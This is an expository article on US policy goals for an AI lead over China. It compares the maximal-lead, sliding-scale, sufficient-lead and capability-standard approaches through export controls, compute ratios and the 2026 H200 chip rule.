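# Sufficient-lead and threshold alternatives to maximal AI advantage

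## What it means to set a goal for an AI lead

An AI lead is how far one country's artificial intelligence is ahead of another's. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. American officials have said for some years that they want the largest lead they can get. A government could instead try to stay a fixed distance ahead of its rival, or to hold a lead long enough for a particular purpose, such as slowing down for safety work or negotiating an agreement. It could also decide what its own AI must be able to do, regardless of the gap. Several people and institutions have proposed such goals since 2021, though some of the proposals, read closely, amount to seeking the largest possible lead, with a specific number as the target.

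### Compute, frontier models and export controls

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, takes a great deal of compute, and so does serving it to customers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that compute is the most important ingredient of AI development because talent, data and better algorithms count for little without enough of it.

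American companies, Nvidia above all, design the best AI chips, which gives Washington some influence over the size of the lead. Its main tool is export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods to certain buyers without a government licence. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep its most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making such chips, out of China. For years the controls covered selling chips but not providing remote access to them, so a Chinese company could rent American chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to close that route. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in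 data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there.

Export controls slow a rival without stopping it. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) said that controls had made large-scale compute hard for Chinese developers to get, but had also pushed Beijing into a much more determined effort to make its own chips. Chinese chips made up about 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. A government that sets a target for its lead can therefore influence the size of that lead but cannot determine it, because the rival's efforts also affect it.

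### Months, ratios and generations

A lead in months is the time between the day one country's best model reaches some level of ability and the day the other country's best model does. Chan put Chinese models "several months or more" behind in April 2026. Months are a useful unit for judging how much time a country has to spare, but a six-month lead is a larger gap in ability when progress is fast than when it is slow.

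A compute ratio divides one side's computing power by the other's, and the result depends on what each total includes. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives the United States roughly ten times China's compute in its text, but its chart puts the American share at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, includes estimates that compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Export policy acts more directly on the compute ratio than on other measures of a lead. By Rhodium's estimates, strictly enforcing export controls and withdrawing export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip would together raise the 2027 ratio from six to twelve.

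Chip generations are successive designs, each faster than the last. Counting them measures the quality of a country's hardware but not the quantity. RAND judged China's best chips to be about four years behind the American state of the art, and estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. A country with older chips can make up some of the difference by using more of them, but this requires more electricity and harder engineering.

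A lead can be large in one of these units and small in another, so choosing the unit is a good part of choosing the goal. In the spring of 2025, RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, although the United States had ten times the compute and chips four years newer. RAND's explanation was that companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country short of chips can still gather enough of them for one excellent model, but the shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier and how widely they can deploy what they build. The forecast of parity was probably too early, given Chan's estimate a year later. Even so, it would have given an American government cause for alarm that spring if the goal was a twelve-month lead, but not if the goal was a five-to-one advantage in compute.

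A goal for an AI lead also depends on what the lead is in. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable model than about efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in factories and robots. A country could be well ahead in all of these areas and still be months behind on a measure of model capability.

### The maximal-lead goal and the alternatives

The maximal-lead goal is to make the lead as large as possible, with no point at which it counts as enough. One of its clearest official statements is in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). Sullivan said the United States had previously worked on a "sliding scale", under which it needed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies, but that for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead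 as possible". He spoke a few weeks before the first broad controls on selling such chips to China.

Sullivan gave up the first alternative, staying a set distance ahead. A sliding scale is an export rule that keeps the rival that distance behind, so the limit on what can be sold moves forward as the technology advances. If the distance is two generations, American companies may sell a chip once it is two generations old, and they can sell another older chip each time a new generation comes out.

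A second alternative starts from what the lead is for. One purpose is to give the leading country time for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that if export controls put the United States two years ahead, it might use six months of that time to make sure its systems are safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he went further and called for slowing the rate at which models improve, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. This approach, called pacing, means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Others want a lead for bargaining, on the theory that a rival who is well behind has more reason to agree to terms.

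Both alternatives are sufficient-lead goals, meaning that the government aims to hold a stated lead it judges adequate for a purpose such as security, safety work or bargaining. In practice they can call for the same measures as the maximal-lead goal, so an observer could follow a policy for years without being able to tell which goal it serves. Rhodium Group observed that anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits will also think the United States can accept them only if China slows down too, and that this amounts to a case for the tightest possible controls.

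The remaining alternative is a capability standard, a list of things a country must be able to do regardless of what its rival has. Bauschard (2026) comes close to stating one in *The Race to What?*, an essay criticising Amodei's argument, when he writes that democracies should keep enough technological, economic and military capability to deter aggression and defend themselves. He also asks which capabilities a lead is supposed to be in, by how much, and for how long. His own formula would need similar answers before anyone could apply it. A working standard would name tasks, such as finding and repairing the serious flaws in the software that runs the power grid within some number of days. Even that standard would depend partly on the rival, since how fast the repairs have to be depends on how fast an attacker can find the flaws.

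### Floors and ceilings

A number in a policy may be a floor, the smallest lead the government will accept, or a ceiling, the largest lead it will seek. The number alone does not make the policy an alternative to the maximal-lead goal, because a government can set a floor and still seek the largest lead possible.

Suppose a government wants a lead of at least twelve months. At ten months, it becomes alarmed and tightens its controls. At fourteen, it is calm but still makes sacrifices to reach fifteen, and then sixteen. It differs from a government that wants the largest possible lead only in when it becomes alarmed. Now suppose it adds a ceiling of eighteen months. Once the lead reaches eighteen months, the government stops spending money, using diplomatic influence or sacrificing its own companies' sales to widen it. It need not give the rival anything or limit its own uses of AI. The lead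 may still grow past eighteen months if the rival stumbles, because the ceiling applies only to what the government does to widen it.

Most of the numbers in American policy documents are floors. In 2021, *The Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, urged the country to stay "at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in microelectronics. The sliding scale that Sullivan described used almost the same distance, but with "only" in place of "at least", which makes it a ceiling instead of a floor.

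In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), wrote to the Commerce Secretary proposing to hold China's total compute to "no more than" 10 percent of America's. He also asked for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap", so ten to one was a minimum, and twenty to one would satisfy the proposal better. Anthropic's 2026 paper also combines a specific figure with a growing lead. The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, partly to give democracies time to set rules for the technology and partly to improve the prospects of safety talks with China. In the future it hopes for, the lead is 12 to 24 months "and the lead is growing". The paper doesn't calculate how long a lead would be enough, for example by adding six months of safety work to a year of margin to get eighteen months.

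Moolenaar's letter also included a moving limit on individual chips, which is easy to confuse with a sliding scale. He objected to tying the limit to American technology, for example by selling China the fourth-best American chip, and proposed tying it to the best chip China can make for itself in commercial quantities. He later put the idea into a bill, H.R. 8306, which would cap exports at 110 percent of that level, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*.

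Suppose the best American chip scores 1,000, each generation doubles that score, and China's best home-made chip scores 100. Under a sliding scale of two generations, China may buy a chip that scores 250, a quarter of the best. Two generations later, the best American chip scores 4,000 and China may buy one that scores 1,000, still a quarter. Under the 110 percent rule, China may buy a chip that scores 110, about a ninth of the best. If its own industry makes no progress, it may still buy only a 110 two generations later, when the best American chip scores about 36 times as much. The sliding scale keeps the ratio between the best American chip and the best chip China may buy fixed, while the 110 percent rule lets that ratio grow for as long as American chips improve faster than Chinese ones.

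### Why a stated goal might change how a lead feels

A ceiling might matter for psychological as well as budgetary reasons. People usually judge an outcome by comparing it with some level they have in mind, called the reference point, rather than by its absolute size. They count it as a gain if it lies above that level and a loss if it lies below. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so that losing $100 hurts more than finding $100 pleases. Both ideas are part of prospect theory, a theory of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Psychologists still argue about how general loss aversion is, but the claim that people judge by reference points is better supported.

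People judge outcomes against a reference point, which is often the status quo but can be a goal. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as Reference Points*, argued that people who adopt a goal treat falling short of it as a loss, and that they show both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further step away from the goal matters less than the one before. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, retells one of their examples. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets herself a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and each stops, exhausted, after 35. Both have done ten more than usual, but only Sally has reached her goal. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, a large field study, found a similar pattern in how runners' satisfaction varied with how far they finished from their target times. It showed loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, plus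 a sudden jump in satisfaction at the target itself.

If goals work the same way for AI leads, officials with a goal of six months would see a nine-month lead as a comfortable surplus, while officials with a goal of twelve months would see it as a loss and might accept more risk or expense to close the gap. The goal of a maximal lead sets no figure that the current lead could exceed, so officials pursuing it have to take a reference point from somewhere else, perhaps last year's lead or the lead the country could have had with stricter controls. The experiments on individuals cannot settle whether governments respond to goals as marathon runners do.

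### Where the positions part

Supporters of these goals disagree about whether extra advantage eventually stops mattering, so that the thirteenth month of lead is worth much less than the third. They also disagree about whether a country can slow down or bargain from a lead without losing it. It is uncertain whether stating a limited goal would change what leaders experience as a loss, and therefore the measures they are ready to take. States have set limited standards before, for battle fleets and nuclear forces, and historians can ask whether those standards held once the rival began to build. A country also needs a measurement good enough to show whether it has met its target. A limited goal could change a rival's behaviour only if the rival could check it or had some reason to believe in it.

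## The case for the largest possible lead

American officials adopted the maximal-lead goal for computer chips first and for AI as a whole only later. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan named three families of technology that he expected to matter most in the coming decade: biotechnology, clean energy, and computing, including AI. He called them "force multipliers" and wanted the United States to lead in all of them. But when he replaced the sliding scale with the goal of the largest possible lead, his examples were chips, not AI models.

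Earlier that year, the United States and its allies had used export controls to cut Russia off from much of their technology, and Sullivan said Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that controls could keep technology from a rival and, over time, might also weaken its forces on the battlefield.

Kevin Wolf, a former official at the Bureau of Industry and Security, saw the new goal as a sharp break with earlier practice. *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) is an interview with him published days after the first broad chip controls. Wolf explained that since the 1990s, officials had mostly controlled items with an identifiable link to a weapon, such as a part that works at a frequency used in military radar. But modern weapons also depend on advanced computing, which depends on advanced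 chips, which depend on particular machines, software and skilled people. The October 2022 controls covered all of these, although most of their uses are commercial.

President Donald Trump broadened the goal in an executive order of January 2025, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global AI dominance". He used almost the same words that December in a White House (2025) order against state AI laws. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, opens with his call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The reasoning, in a passage that Asia Times quoted, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

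Dominance in this sense differs from Sullivan's aim, because a country could dominate the world market with a small technical lead, or hold a large lead and sell little abroad. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research organisation, observed that the Biden administration had relied heavily on restricting chip exports, whereas Trump's plan promotes American AI overseas. The two aims conflict over China, because every chip an American company sells there adds to both the company's market share and China's compute.

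Trump's licensing decisions reflect that conflict. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, recounted that the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved the much more capable H200 in December. China had not received any H200s by April 2026, possibly because its own government was resisting them. Feith argued that selling as many chips as possible to China could weaken America's wider position, since Chinese firms would use them to train better models and compete in other countries. Sullivan had similarly complained in the summer of 2025 that the administration's actions did not match the Action Plan's language on denying China compute.

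Trump's recent remarks have varied too. In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). By November he was more accommodating, telling CBS that he didn't mind guardrails so long as regulation did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Taken literally, that is a much less ambitious goal than dominance, and the United States could achieve it with no lead at all. But he was answering an interviewer's question and probably did not mean to set a new goal.

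### Why supporters name no stopping point

The argument for an unlimited lead is scattered across speeches, testimony and interviews. It begins with the idea that AI is a force multiplier, because it can help a country design weapons, analyse intelligence, organise supplies and put economic pressure on other states. A navy can have enough torpedoes, which are useful only in a naval war, but it is hard to name a point at which a country would have no use for better AI.

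It is also hard to know in advance how much of a lead will be enough. In a 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said governments had to plan for transformative AI arriving within a couple of years, though he did not think this was certain. Suppose a president's advisers say that a three-month lead will be enough if progress stays gradual, but that the country will need twenty-four months if AI begins to automate weapons research. A twelve-month goal would be wasteful in the first case and inadequate in the second. Supporters of the maximal-lead goal conclude that the country should seek the largest lead it can get.

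Sullivan himself drew a more cautious conclusion from the same uncertainty. Labenz asked him whether the United States and China would both have to stop seeking "strategic dominance" before their rivalry could become stable. Sullivan replied that it was too soon for firm declarations either way, because nobody yet understood what the two countries were dealing with. His answer gives a government good reason not to commit to a specific length of lead, but it does not show that another month of lead is worth whatever sacrifice it requires.

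Supporters also argue that a larger lead now would compound. More compute would allow more experiments, which would produce better models. Those models would speed up the next round of research and bring in revenue that pays for more chips, so the lead would grow by itself. Feith expects compute to decide the competition because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. He cited estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach seventeen times by 2027. He also cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington research organisation, that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

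A country with more compute can widen its lead over time. Suppose two countries start level, and one doubles the capability of its AI every six months while the other, with less compute, takes eight. After two years, the faster country has doubled its capability four times. The slower country needs 32 months to do the same, so it is eight months behind. After four years, the faster country has doubled its capability eight times, which takes the slower one 64 months, so the lead has grown to 16 months. If both countries doubled at the same speed, they would stay level.

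The example assumes that extra compute keeps making research faster and that the slower country can't copy the leader's results. Both assumptions are disputable. Feith himself complained that Chinese labs were copying American models on a large scale through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers to huge numbers of questions.

Supporters also have a tactical reason to avoid naming a figure. If Washington announced that a twelve-month lead was enough, Beijing would know how far it could advance before meeting new controls, and American chip companies could press for more sales whenever the lead reached thirteen. Companies do behave this way around export limits. In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, an appraisal of the Biden administration's policy for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) describe how Nvidia developed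 chips for China that went right up to the permitted performance, and note that sales figures suggest Chinese firms rushed to buy Dutch chipmaking machines before controls took effect. Wolf thought that fear of stockpiling was probably one reason the American government put its October 2022 controls into force at once, without asking for public comment.

But all of this happened while the United States was seeking the largest possible lead. Exporters have to know what they may sell, so an export rule needs a published limit whatever its goal. Vagueness can also help lobbyists. Michael Froman, a former US trade representative whom Klumpp and Hensing quote, warned that without clear principles for extending the controls and adjusting their thresholds, officials might decide case by case and in response to "special pleading". The tactical argument is therefore a better reason to keep a target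 secret than to have no target.

The last part of the argument is that a country might never recover from having too small a lead. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that no other country should get so far ahead that it could put the United States at risk and leave it with "nothing we can do about it". If advantages compound, a country that falls behind keeps falling further behind, and later governments may have no way to catch up. Supporters therefore treat extra lead as insurance, because a government that pursues too large a lead wastes money and annoys its allies, but its successors can change course.

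This is a good argument for a safety margin. The size of the margin needed depends on how quickly a rival could catch up and overtake. A rival that could gain at most six months in a year would justify a smaller margin than one that could gain two years. The argument supports an unlimited lead only if the rival's possible speed has no known upper bound. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way. Labenz worried that if each side expected the other to seek dominance, they would enter an arms race that neither could easily monitor, since satellites can photograph a missile silo but not what is happening inside a data centre.

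Labenz also compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Japan's leaders to fight while they still could. Sullivan thought the comparison was weak. He said the controls covered only the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and he had seen no sign that China had decided to go to war over them. He favored competing hard while keeping up intensive diplomacy, as he believed the Biden administration had done in its later years.

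### What the policy achieved and what it cost

Klumpp and Hensing judged the Biden administration's policy by whether it had widened the American lead, and concluded that it probably had, at least for a time. Some of the measures they counted built up American capacity, above all the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for domestic chip manufacturing and research. Spending on factory construction rose steeply afterwards. Other measures held China back through export controls and limits on investment.

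The evidence that China slowed down is weaker than the evidence that America built more. Chinese chipmakers had serious trouble getting equipment, support and spare parts. But analysts who took apart Chinese chips in August 2024 estimated that the country's manufacturers were only about three years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader. The Chinese company Tencent had reportedly trained a highly competitive model on H20 chips, which American firms could legally sell to China at the time. Klumpp and Hensing thought the evidence was still too incomplete to settle whether the measures had made the United States safer.

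They gave less weight to the objection that controls had backfired by spurring China to make its own chips. They argued that China's drive for self-reliance was well under way before the main controls, and that access to American products would have made it easier for Chinese firms to copy the technology. Feith made the same case to the Senate, pointing out that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls.

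Klumpp and Hensing cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study estimating that the controls reduced the market value of affected American companies by $130 billion. The companies lost business ties in China without replacing them in other countries, and their revenue, profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. The $130 billion reflects the future profits investors expected the companies to lose, so it can't simply be added to the $52.7 billion in public money.

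Lost sales could also reduce the lead itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned that excessive controls would cut the revenue that pays for innovation. A study by Andreas Schumacher, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no sign of this in the short term. Companies affected by the 2022 controls had since increased their research and development spending by 68 percent, compared with 27 percent at unaffected companies. Schumacher cautioned that conditions particular to the industry might explain the difference. The AI boom, for example, would have raised research budgets at many of the affected companies with or without controls. The figures make it hard to argue that controls crippled American research, but research might have grown even faster without them.

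Klumpp and Hensing attribute most of the cost to the aim itself rather than to poor execution. A government that wants to keep a rival from building a particular missile can control a few parts, but one that wants the widest possible lead in a technology with thousands of uses has to control much more, and keep adding to the list as the rival finds ways round the controls. Chips were unusually well suited to controls because a handful of companies in Europe and Japan make equipment that is extremely hard to replace. Even so, the US government widened its controls in 2023 and twice more in 2024. Klumpp and Hensing expect that comparable restrictions on biotechnology, which has few such chokepoints, would have to be broader still and would do more economic damage.

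The Biden administration described its approach as "a small yard with a high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Klumpp and Hensing considered "as large of a lead as possible" the more accurate slogan. Labenz made a related criticism to Sullivan in 2025, saying that defenders of the export controls had first talked about keeping advanced military applications from China, then about keeping frontier models from it, and finally about ensuring America could run ten times as many AI workers. He suggested that Chinese citizens might see this as an attempt to deny them AI doctors. Sullivan denied any such intention. He said the aim was still a national security advantage, but that chips had both military and civilian uses and there was no practical way to sell them for only one.

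Despite the costs, Klumpp and Hensing judged the strategy reasonable for the United States. They accepted that these technologies multiply military power and that China intends to reshape the international order and has growing means to do so. Some critics of the strategy would rather keep China dependent on American technology, so that Washington can threaten to withdraw it in a crisis. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, for example, has argued that the United States loses this leverage if China expects to be cut off whatever it does. Klumpp and Hensing doubted that the threat would stop Beijing from attacking Taiwan. In their view, the leverage was disappearing anyway, because Beijing had long been working to end its dependence.

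Their comparison supports denying China some technology but gives little basis for deciding how much. A government can refuse to sell its best chips and still decide that a lead of two generations, or of eighteen months, is enough. Two of Klumpp and Hensing's recommendations suggest some kind of limit. They advised Washington to avoid measures that seem designed to hold back China's economy in general, and to remain open to lifting restrictions if Beijing's conduct changed in a credible and lasting way.

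### Sullivan's view in 2026

In October 2026, four years after his speech, Sullivan told a Harvard forum that America led China in frontier AI by about six months, largely because it had better access to advanced chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He said that China produces only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. Ylli Bajraktari, who once led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, agreed that America was still ahead in frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

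The policy Sullivan announced in 2022 did not aim for a lead of any particular size, so it is hard to say whether a six-month lead counts as success. The lead might have been smaller without the controls, and his figures on smuggling and remote access suggest that it might have been larger with better enforcement. A supporter could conclude that the controls need tightening, while a critic could conclude that four years of effort achieved very little.

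Sullivan also said that perhaps the most important race was to avoid "a race to the bottom", in which each country is so intent on winning that neither takes the steps needed to make AI do more good than harm. He rejected Senator Ted Cruz's argument that any killer robots should be American, saying he saw no difference between American and Chinese ones. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on pacing frontier AI development, but expected the two governments would eventually have to negotiate.

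## The case for staying a set distance ahead

The sliding scale that Sullivan gave up in 2022 still has supporters, and some of their reasoning has returned to American policy. A government using this approach has to decide how far ahead to stay, in chip generations or in months, and then review its limit on sales regularly, because an unrevised limit falls further behind the frontier every year.

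The length of a lead measured in chip generations depends on how often chip companies release new designs, so two generations could mean four years in one decade and two years in the next. A limit based on a chip's age is steadier, but if progress stalled, it could let China buy a chip that was still the best in the world.

### Two generations

Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, that early export controls set limits using a few hardware measurements, most of which changed little from year to year. Such limits are easy to keep current when products improve slowly. AI chips improve quickly, so officials have to revise the limits more often and have less time to study the effects of each revision.

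In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States stay two generations ahead of a rival's industry. An export rule sets a different distance, between the best American chip and the best one China may buy. If Chinese factories were only one generation behind, the United States would miss the commission's target, and a two-generation export rule would offer China nothing it couldn't make at home. If they were four generations behind, the United States would exceed the target, but the same rule would let Chinese companies use chips two generations better than China could make.

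### Triolo's argument

Triolo makes the most complete recent case for returning to a sliding scale. He is a partner and senior vice president for China at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on business there and so has a commercial interest in easier trade.

Triolo first argues that fixed limits quickly go out of date. The October 2022 rules treated logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre processes as advanced, although the leading manufacturers had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres. (Smaller numbers refer to newer processes.) For AI chips, officials kept changing the limit. Nvidia designed a chip to comply with the 2022 rules, and the government tightened them in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rules, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for that too. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed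 the H20 decision, noted that Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit. Triolo would prefer a published scale with regular reviews, so that companies could plan for changes.

Triolo also argues that broad denial of technology to China leads it to replace American products and to retaliate. Chinese toolmakers now test and improve their tools in Chinese chip factories that can't buy American ones. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems need. Triolo expects the United States to take years to find other supplies.

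The evidence that chip controls caused China's drive for self-reliance and its rare earth licences is mixed. The drive began before the main controls, as Klumpp and Hensing argued, and Beijing announced the licences two days after Trump's April 2025 tariffs. The controls may have contributed to both, but a sliding scale would probably not have prevented either.

Triolo also argues that the United States gains from selling. Sales pay for research and keep Chinese developers working with American hardware and software. They also help American companies see what Chinese industry is doing, which became harder when the controls forced them to withdraw staff from Chinese factories. He adds that a narrower list would be easier to enforce, since investigators could ignore smuggled chips from several years ago and concentrate on the newest.

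The leverage argument has a practical weakness because China can refuse to buy the chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted to sell China less advanced chips so that its developers would remain "addicted" to American technology. By Triolo's own account, Beijing reacted badly to this talk and probably told Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

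Triolo proposes a standing panel of technical experts from industry and regular reviews of the limits, with safeguards on who can use the chips. He is less clear about how large the lead should be. He suggests defining "cutting-edge" AI chips as those at the level of Nvidia's Rubin design, due later in 2026, or Feynman, due in 2028. When he wrote, the best chips in use were Blackwells, the generation before Rubin. Read literally, his definition would have let China buy the best chips American companies had. He also wants the scale to be acceptable to the industry, which would give the sellers a large say in how far ahead their country stays. A more cautious government could adopt his system of reviews and still insist on a two-generation lead.

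### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip from the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. Triolo writes that Huang and Sacks persuaded him by arguing that the chip was a full generation, or more than 18 months, behind the cutting edge.

Eighteen months seems to be the chip's age rather than how long ago something better replaced it. Companies first used the H200 commercially in the second quarter of 2024, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), so by December 2025 it was a year and a half old or slightly more. But American buyers moved to more advanced chips only in early 2025. By that measure, the H200 had been behind the frontier for less than a year.

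The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a chip qualifies if its total processing performance, a measure of how fast it performs operations, is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory, is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The processing limit is 13 times higher than the old one, according to McGuire's critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*.

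The rule also caps exports of each product to China at 50 percent of the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders and that the Chinese military won't use the chips. The chips also have to pass through an American laboratory for testing, which allows the government to collect a 25 percent import tariff on them.

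The rule's limits are fixed numbers, and no formula raises them when Nvidia releases a better chip, even though the argument for the rule came from a sliding scale. CNAS pointed out that the administration could change the rule at any time or approve exports above the limits. American chip companies therefore got neither a ban nor a predictable schedule. McGuire accepted that the rule created no explicit sliding scale, but feared that its logic would set a precedent for selling China more advanced chips later.

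### Why a lag in chips is not a lag in compute

McGuire objected above all to the number of chips. He put the cap at around one million H200s, half of the two million or so that analysts thought Nvidia had sold in the United States. He calculated that importing one million would increase the compute China installed in 2026 by 250 percent over what its own chips would provide. His figure implies that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s that year. CNAS's estimate was almost the same, at 390,000, but it averaged two very different forecasts and could prove much too low if China solved its shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

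McGuire then applied the 50 percent formula to the GB300, a Blackwell chip. The formula could allow the sale of 2.5 million in 2027, which he calculated would increase what China installs that year by over 1,000 percent. The increase would be larger because American companies buy more of the newer chips, which raises the cap, and because each chip is faster.

The percentage depends heavily on how many chips China makes itself. Suppose one GB300 does the work of two and a half H200s. Then 2.5 million GB300s would equal 6.25 million H200s, an increase of 1,000 percent if Chinese factories made the equivalent of 625,000 H200s that year, or 500 percent if they made twice as many. McGuire's figures also assume that China buys everything the cap allows within a year, so they are better read as estimates of what the policy would permit than as forecasts of what China would get.

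His point holds even if the figures are too high. Suppose American companies install two million new chips in a year, each twice as fast as the previous generation, and China is allowed to buy only previous-generation chips. If China buys one million, it adds a quarter as much compute as the United States. If it buys four million, it adds just as much as the United States, even though its chips are still one generation behind.

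A volume cap therefore affects the compute ratio at least as much as the lag does. Suppose the United States tripled the compute it installed every year, with a new generation of chips each time, and China could buy half as many of each generation one year later. China's imports each year would equal half of what the United States had installed the year before, or a sixth of what it was installing that year, and this ratio would stay constant. American installation would take nearly twenty months to grow sixfold, so a one-year lag in chips would become a lag of nearly twenty months in new imported compute.

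Chinese production would reduce that advantage. If it added another sixth, the ratio would fall to three to one with no change in the export rule. To keep the ratio at six to one, a government would have to lower the cap as Chinese factories improved, even though the chips on sale were still one generation old.

The lag in models is harder still to control, because a company can concentrate its chips on one project. CNAS estimated that the rule would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. That was about twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre and nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using worldwide in late 2025. CNAS judged it enough to train models that match or beat the best American ones. Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of each chip, for example with designs that use only part of a model to answer each question.

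Triolo similarly writes that Chinese companies can get "good enough" results by using more of the less advanced chips. He concludes that strict limits on quality do little for American security, whereas McGuire concludes that the United States should sell China no AI chips at all. If they are right that quantity can make up for quality, a sliding scale for individual chips can't guarantee a lead of any particular length. The government would also have to limit total compute, which means estimating how much China makes, smuggles and rents.

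### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the H200 sales can answer that a cap is only an upper limit. The rule's conditions were so strict that even McGuire thought it would block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully. Triolo expected Beijing to stop companies from meeting some of the conditions, such as disclosing their customers. He also stressed that the permitted buyers would be well-known private companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which develop AI overwhelmingly for civilian purposes. CNAS was unconvinced, because a Chinese company can pass chips to others or let the military use them remotely, and an American exporter has little chance of finding out.

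The growth of American compute gives defenders a better argument. The H200 is an old product that American companies have largely stopped buying, so the cap on its exports will hardly rise. CNAS opposed the policy but acknowledged that the American lead would widen if exports stayed fixed while American compute kept roughly tripling each year, as it has historically. A single sale of old chips might narrow the gap for a while without closing it.

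But this argument works only if the limit stays where it is. Under a true sliding scale, China could buy Blackwell chips next and Rubin chips after that, and its purchases would grow with American ones. CNAS warned that applying the H200 formula to Blackwell would hugely increase China's AI capacity. The best defence of the H200 decision is therefore a reason not to make it a sliding scale, unless the scale has a much smaller volume cap.

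### What China bought

China bought far fewer chips than the rule allowed, in large part because of Beijing. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Washington also had not approved any exports by late February. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

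The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to expedite approvals. A sliding scale would be open to similar pressure, because somebody has to decide when a chip is old enough and whether a buyer is acceptable.

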